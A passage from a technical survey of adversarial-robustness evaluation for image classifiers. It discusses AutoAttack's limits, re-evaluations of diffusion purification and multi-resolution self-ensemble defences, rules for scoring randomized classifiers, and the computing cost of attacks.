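| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

(A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures for the first network, 56.80% and 26.42%.) On the first network, the adapted attack found fooling versions of about half of the images on which AutoAttack had failed. It passed AutoAttack's result after three steps, while AutoAttack had taken 4,900, so its success did not come from extra computation.

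AutoAttack made this network look much more robust than the Mądry group's, which kept 44.04%, but the adapted attack makes it look less robust. This removes the evidence that dummy classes made the network more robust, though it doesn't prove that they make a network less robust, because the two networks differ in size.

None of RobustBench's safeguards is designed to catch this defence. The defence has non-zero gradients, its output doesn't vary, and it has no loop at test time. Square probably wouldn't trigger the warning either because, as Yu and colleagues point out, all four attacks share the same definition of success. Using different search methods doesn't help if that definition is wrong.

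### For and against a standard attack

The main argument for a standard attack is that developers are poor judges of their own defences. Developers who choose the attack can stop at the first one that fails, and they have little reason to look for a better one. In the 2020 re-test, a fixed procedure not tailored to any particular defence gave a lower, and therefore more accurate, robustness figure for 48 of 49 networks. Using the same procedure for every network also made results easier to compare, since papers had previously used different attacks with different numbers of steps and restarts.

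For plain adversarial training, the standard figure also seems close to what any known attack can reach. Croce and colleagues report that the two best attacks on the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points, even though many researchers had tried to improve on those results. This is much stronger evidence than a single failed attack, but it isn't proof, since the attacks have a lot in common.

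The argument against a standard attack is that developers can fit a defence to it, even unintentionally. Someone who tries twenty changes to a network and keeps the one with the highest AutoAttack score will sometimes keep a change that only interferes with AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues recognised this danger from the start, so they also ask for adaptive attacks. These take time and skill, and they are optional. When a model has no adaptive result, readers can't tell whether it withstood such attacks or nobody tried them.

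Adding each new attack to the standard set would only partly help. The dummy-class attack would work against later defences of the same kind, but it has no use on a network without dummy classes. Tramèr and colleagues' argument implies that someone could still build a defence that stops the larger set, for instance by hiding the correct answer in the outputs in another way.

A high AutoAttack score is more convincing for a familiar method, such as adversarial training on an ordinary network, than for one that changes how the network computes its features or turns its outputs into a label. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. When time for adaptive attacks is limited, it makes sense to spend it on unfamiliar designs and on the top-ranked models, where an overestimate of robustness does the most damage.

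## Diffusion purification and self-ensembles: defences that add work at test time

RobustBench excludes classifiers with random outputs because they need specially built attacks. This rules out classifiers defended by diffusion purification, which adds random noise to each image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested this defence with AutoAttack in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Later tests of the same defence at that budget found robust accuracy as low as 10%. Better attacks explain much of the drop, but some of it depends on what the testers counted as a successful attack.

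### How purification works

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures, and many image generators are built on one. Nie and colleagues' method, DiffPure, uses it in three steps:

1. Mix the image x with Gaussian noise ε to get √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε.
2. Remove the noise in about 100 small steps. At each step the diffusion model estimates which way the more realistic pictures lie, and the method moves that way and adds a little fresh noise.
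3. Classify the result.

On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 41 colour levels, five times the attacker's budget of 8. More noise hides the attacker's change better but also erases more of the object. Nie and colleagues proved that the noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. They also proved a limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean one, but this limit is never smaller than the attacker's change, so it doesn't guarantee that purification removes any of that change.

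Standard attacks have trouble with DiffPure for two reasons. The noise changes the gradient from run to run. Backpropagation also has to store the internal values of every pass through the diffusion model, so 100 steps take about 100 times the memory of one. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists both problems, along with vanishing and exploding gradients, as reasons automatic attacks fail against purification.

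Nie and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 runs. To save memory, they computed each gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards from the purified image. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

One of their own results was a reason for caution, because robust accuracy was only 39.86% when they removed the noise deterministically. They took this to mean that randomness strengthens the defence, but it could also be weakening the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws, and concluded that purification mainly avoids effective attack directions and does not remove the perturbation.

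### Repairing the gradient

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shortened purification process. The shortened process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so backpropagation fits in memory. The attack uses it only to compute gradients, and succeeds only if the final image fools the full defence.

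Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, computed exact gradients by checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and recomputes the internal values one step at a time during the backward pass. This adds about one extra forward pass. All figures below are for the same type of classifier, and each finished image was scored on a single purification.

| Test | Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
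|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD-style, with a stand-in | identity | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | shortened process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | shortened process | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps | exact | 48.05% |

With PGD, the better gradient alone lowered robust accuracy by 27.5 points. Switching from AutoAttack to PGD with the same gradient lowered it by 16.8 points. AutoAttack probably does worse because random noise makes APGD's rule for shortening its steps less reliable.

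*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion models make structured changes even to clean images, so the identity stand-in works poorly here. Blurring and JPEG compression, by contrast, leave clean images nearly unchanged.

Exact gradients did no better than Lee and Kim's approximation in this table, although Kassis and colleagues took only 10 attack steps and Lee and Kim took 200. *ADBM* (2024) also computed full gradients and measured 45.83% for a version of DiffPure that had originally scored 71.29%. The three separate corrected evaluations gave results between 45% and 49%.

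Attacks that compute full gradients can still compute them incorrectly. Kassis and colleagues found that a common software library rounded the time of each step differently from the checkpointing code, and over 100 steps the resulting error grew as large as the gradient itself. An earlier full-gradient attack by another group left 62.11% accuracy, while theirs left 48.05%, and they attribute the gap to such faults. But they also averaged over 128 runs per step, where earlier tests had typically used 10 to 20. They measured the gradient getting steadier up to about 64 runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from fixing the faults and how much from averaging over more runs.

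The worst error affected a later defence, MimicDiffusion. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising, by following the gradient of a distance between the input and the image being generated. An attack must then differentiate that gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default, so the gradient computed for the attack contained almost no information about the input. The reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing part of the attack's gradient restored, and the label chosen by a vote of 128 runs, it was 25.78%.

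### When has a random classifier been fooled?

A randomized classifier may mislabel an image on one run and label it correctly on the next, so one wrong label isn't enough to tell whether the image fools it. Let q be the probability that a run mislabels the altered image. The table shows how often an attack counts as successful under five rules, assuming that the runs are independent and all wrong runs give the same label.

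| The attack succeeds if the label is wrong on | Formula | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one run | q | 30% | 60% |
| at least one of ten runs | 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ | 97.2% | 99.99% |
| all of ten runs | q¹⁰ | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
| a majority of 11 runs | binomial sum | 7.8% | 75% |
| a majority of 101 runs | binomial sum | 0.0013% | 98% |

If every image in a test had q = 0.3, the same images, attack and network would give an attack failure rate of 70% under the first rule, 2.8% under the second and almost exactly 100% under the last.

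Voting protects the classifier only while q is below one half, and makes an error more likely when q is above it. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) measured both effects on a network with noise inside its layers. A vote of 50 runs was about 8 points more accurate than a single run under weak attacks, but less accurate under strong ones.

A vote over infinitely many runs is deterministic, so it is an ordinary classifier and each image still has a true distance. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) validates its attacks against a similar fixed classifier that averages infinitely many runs.

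The appropriate rule depends on how people use the classifier. If a spam filter runs once per message, a spammer can send the same picture until it gets through, so even the "at least one of ten" rule may understate the risk. A login system, by contrast, may block an account after a few attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that scoring a single run understates the risk from resubmission, and proposed counting an attack as successful if the classifier fails on any of several runs.

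The any-run rule can also count errors that no attack caused. If a clean image has a 5% chance of being misclassified on each run, it has a 40% chance of being misclassified at least once in ten runs. Kassis and colleagues apply the rule to attacked images but measure clean accuracy on a single run, so some of the drop from clean to attacked accuracy would probably occur without an attack.

### What survives a vote

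Kassis and colleagues tested two purification defences, DiffPure and GDMP, under both rules, using 256 CIFAR-10 images and a larger classifier than before. GDMP purifies each image four times and steers the result to stay close to the input.

| Runs | DiffPure, every run must be right | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, every run must be right | GDMP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
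| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

DiffPure's clean accuracy was 89.06% on a single run and 92.19% with a vote over 128 runs. Its attack failure rate was therefore about 19% when one misclassification in ten runs counted as a successful attack, and 52% with the 128-run vote, even though the attack on that vote averaged its gradients over more runs.

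The smaller votes probably understate robustness, because the attack checks for success after each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first success, even if it is due to chance. With q = 0.3, six or more of ten runs go wrong 4.7% of the time, so 100 checks with fresh noise have a 99% chance of producing at least one wrong vote. Checking the finished images again with new noise would remove this effect. At q = 0.3, a majority of 128 runs is extremely unlikely to go wrong by chance, so 47.72% is the most informative figure in the table.

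This figure is still an upper limit, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 42% to 54%. Some robustness does seem to remain after the vote. But Nie and colleagues had presented DiffPure as better than adversarial training, whose best comparable result at the time was about 65%. The leading model in RobustBench's tables now has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

The choice of rule also affects which attack looks strongest. DiffHammer concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool. With corrected gradients, it left DiffPure at 10.16% when one wrong answer in ten runs counted as a failure, against 17.19% for the standard attack. That gap is 18 images out of 256, more than two standard errors, though Kassis and colleagues dismiss such gaps as noise. Under a vote of ten, the two attacks were only three images apart on DiffPure, and DiffHammer did clearly worse than the standard attack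 on GDMP. Concentrating on the easiest runs may well suit the first rule better than the vote.

Kassis and colleagues also defeated the vote with a low-frequency attack, which learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel. Neighbouring pixels then change together, so the noise DiffPure adds hides less of the change. Under this attack, DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 128 votes and 0% on ImageNet with eight. The attack limits changes by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of an L∞ budget, so the result shows that the vote fails against other subtle changes but doesn't lower the 47.72% at 8/255.

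*TARO* (2026) ran the low-frequency attack on two standard purifiers, and both fell to 0.0%. Its own purifier stayed substantially more robust. DiffPure also looked strong in its inventors' tests, but other researchers later found most of its weaknesses.

### The multi-resolution self-ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a random defence that needs less computation in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), the defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and feeds the stacked copies through one network. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each produce logits.

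A rule called CrossMax combines these logits. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. The k-th highest result for each class becomes that class's final score, with k = 3 in the public code.

Suppose there are three layers and k = 2. The first layer gives "cat" a logit of 5 and "dog" a logit of 1, the second gives them 4 and 2, and the third, which an attack has altered, gives them 0 and 20. A plain average would choose "dog", by 7.7 to 3. After CrossMax's subtractions, the "cat" scores are 0, 0 and −20, and the "dog" scores are −4, −2 and 0. The second-highest score is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax chooses "cat".

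This protects the answer from one badly fooled layer, but it also hides information from an attack. The score of −2 for "dog" depends only on the second layer, so the gradient shows no benefit from changing the first layer, even though the attack needs to fool only one more layer to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues report that the inventors claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The inventors had also pushed a blank image towards a class such as "cat", and features of a cat appeared. This suggested that the gradients worked and that the network relied on the same features people use.

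Two tests suggested the opposite. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random draws. They also ran the planted-image test, in which the original attack found only 60% of the planted images, below the 95% that Zimmermann and colleagues require.

They then built a stronger attack, mainly by replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the search and testing the resulting images on the real defence. These figures are for 100 images per dataset at 8/255, and each row adds to the one above, starting from PGD.

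| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Searching without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The public code gave 61.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, below the claimed 72%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original paper's larger models, longer training and added adversarial training. Because nobody had released those models, the re-evaluation doesn't cover them directly.

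The first version of this attack ran in several rounds, and a bug made each round measure its budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported that the change to the image reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and that 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255. The near-zero accuracy in that version was therefore invalid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table shows their corrected results. They now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program.

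Fort ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger model that used all 54 layers of its network, and measured over 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't conflict with the 13.6% figure for another version of the model.

Fort also objects that some successful attacks change what people see. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the model that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. If the image now shows a different object, the new label isn't an error and the attack shouldn't count as a success. But two chosen images can't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their changes resembled the new class.

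### When the attacker runs out of computing time

Limited computing power still restricts how carefully researchers test randomised defences. *NADD* (2026), a newer purification method, averages over 20 runs and uses the identity stand-in for some of its comparisons. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses the stand-in because exact gradients take so much computation, and leaves one defence out of its adaptive test because each evaluation needs three diffusion passes. Such an attack may fail because the researchers lacked the computing power for a better one.

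These attacks require a lot of computing time for a tester but often little for an attacker, who may need to fool the classifier with only one image. On the GPU that Kassis and colleagues used, one attack step with 128 runs took about 53 seconds, so 100 steps on one image take about 88 minutes and cost about $3 if the GPU rents for $2 an hour. Attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at that rate would take more than a year and a half, which is why these tests use a few hundred images.

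Making the defence slower doesn't help much, because it also slows the defender. Purifying one image for a vote of 128 took 26.5 seconds, and the full attack takes about as much computation as classifying 200 images. A 100-step attack on an undefended network also takes a few hundred times as much computation as one classification. Purification increases the computation for attacker and defender by a similar factor, and the defender has to purify every image, including those that haven't been attacked.

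The computation an attack requires protects a classifier when the attacker needs a new fooling image for each use, has little time to make it, or gains too little from it to justify the computation. It protects little when the attacker can prepare one image in advance and reuse it. The computation required can also fall suddenly. Kassis and colleagues made each attack step up to 41 times faster by processing 128 runs together instead of one after another. Lee and Kim's shortened process is an approximation that takes less computation, and under a vote of ten it left DiffPure at 43.75%, only 4.3 points above the result with exact gradients. No practical speed-up would let an attacker find a cryptographic backdoor's fooling images without the key.

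If a defence relies on making attacks take more computation, its evaluation should therefore report how much the most efficient known attack needs, for example in GPU time per image. That figure is also only an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that needs less.
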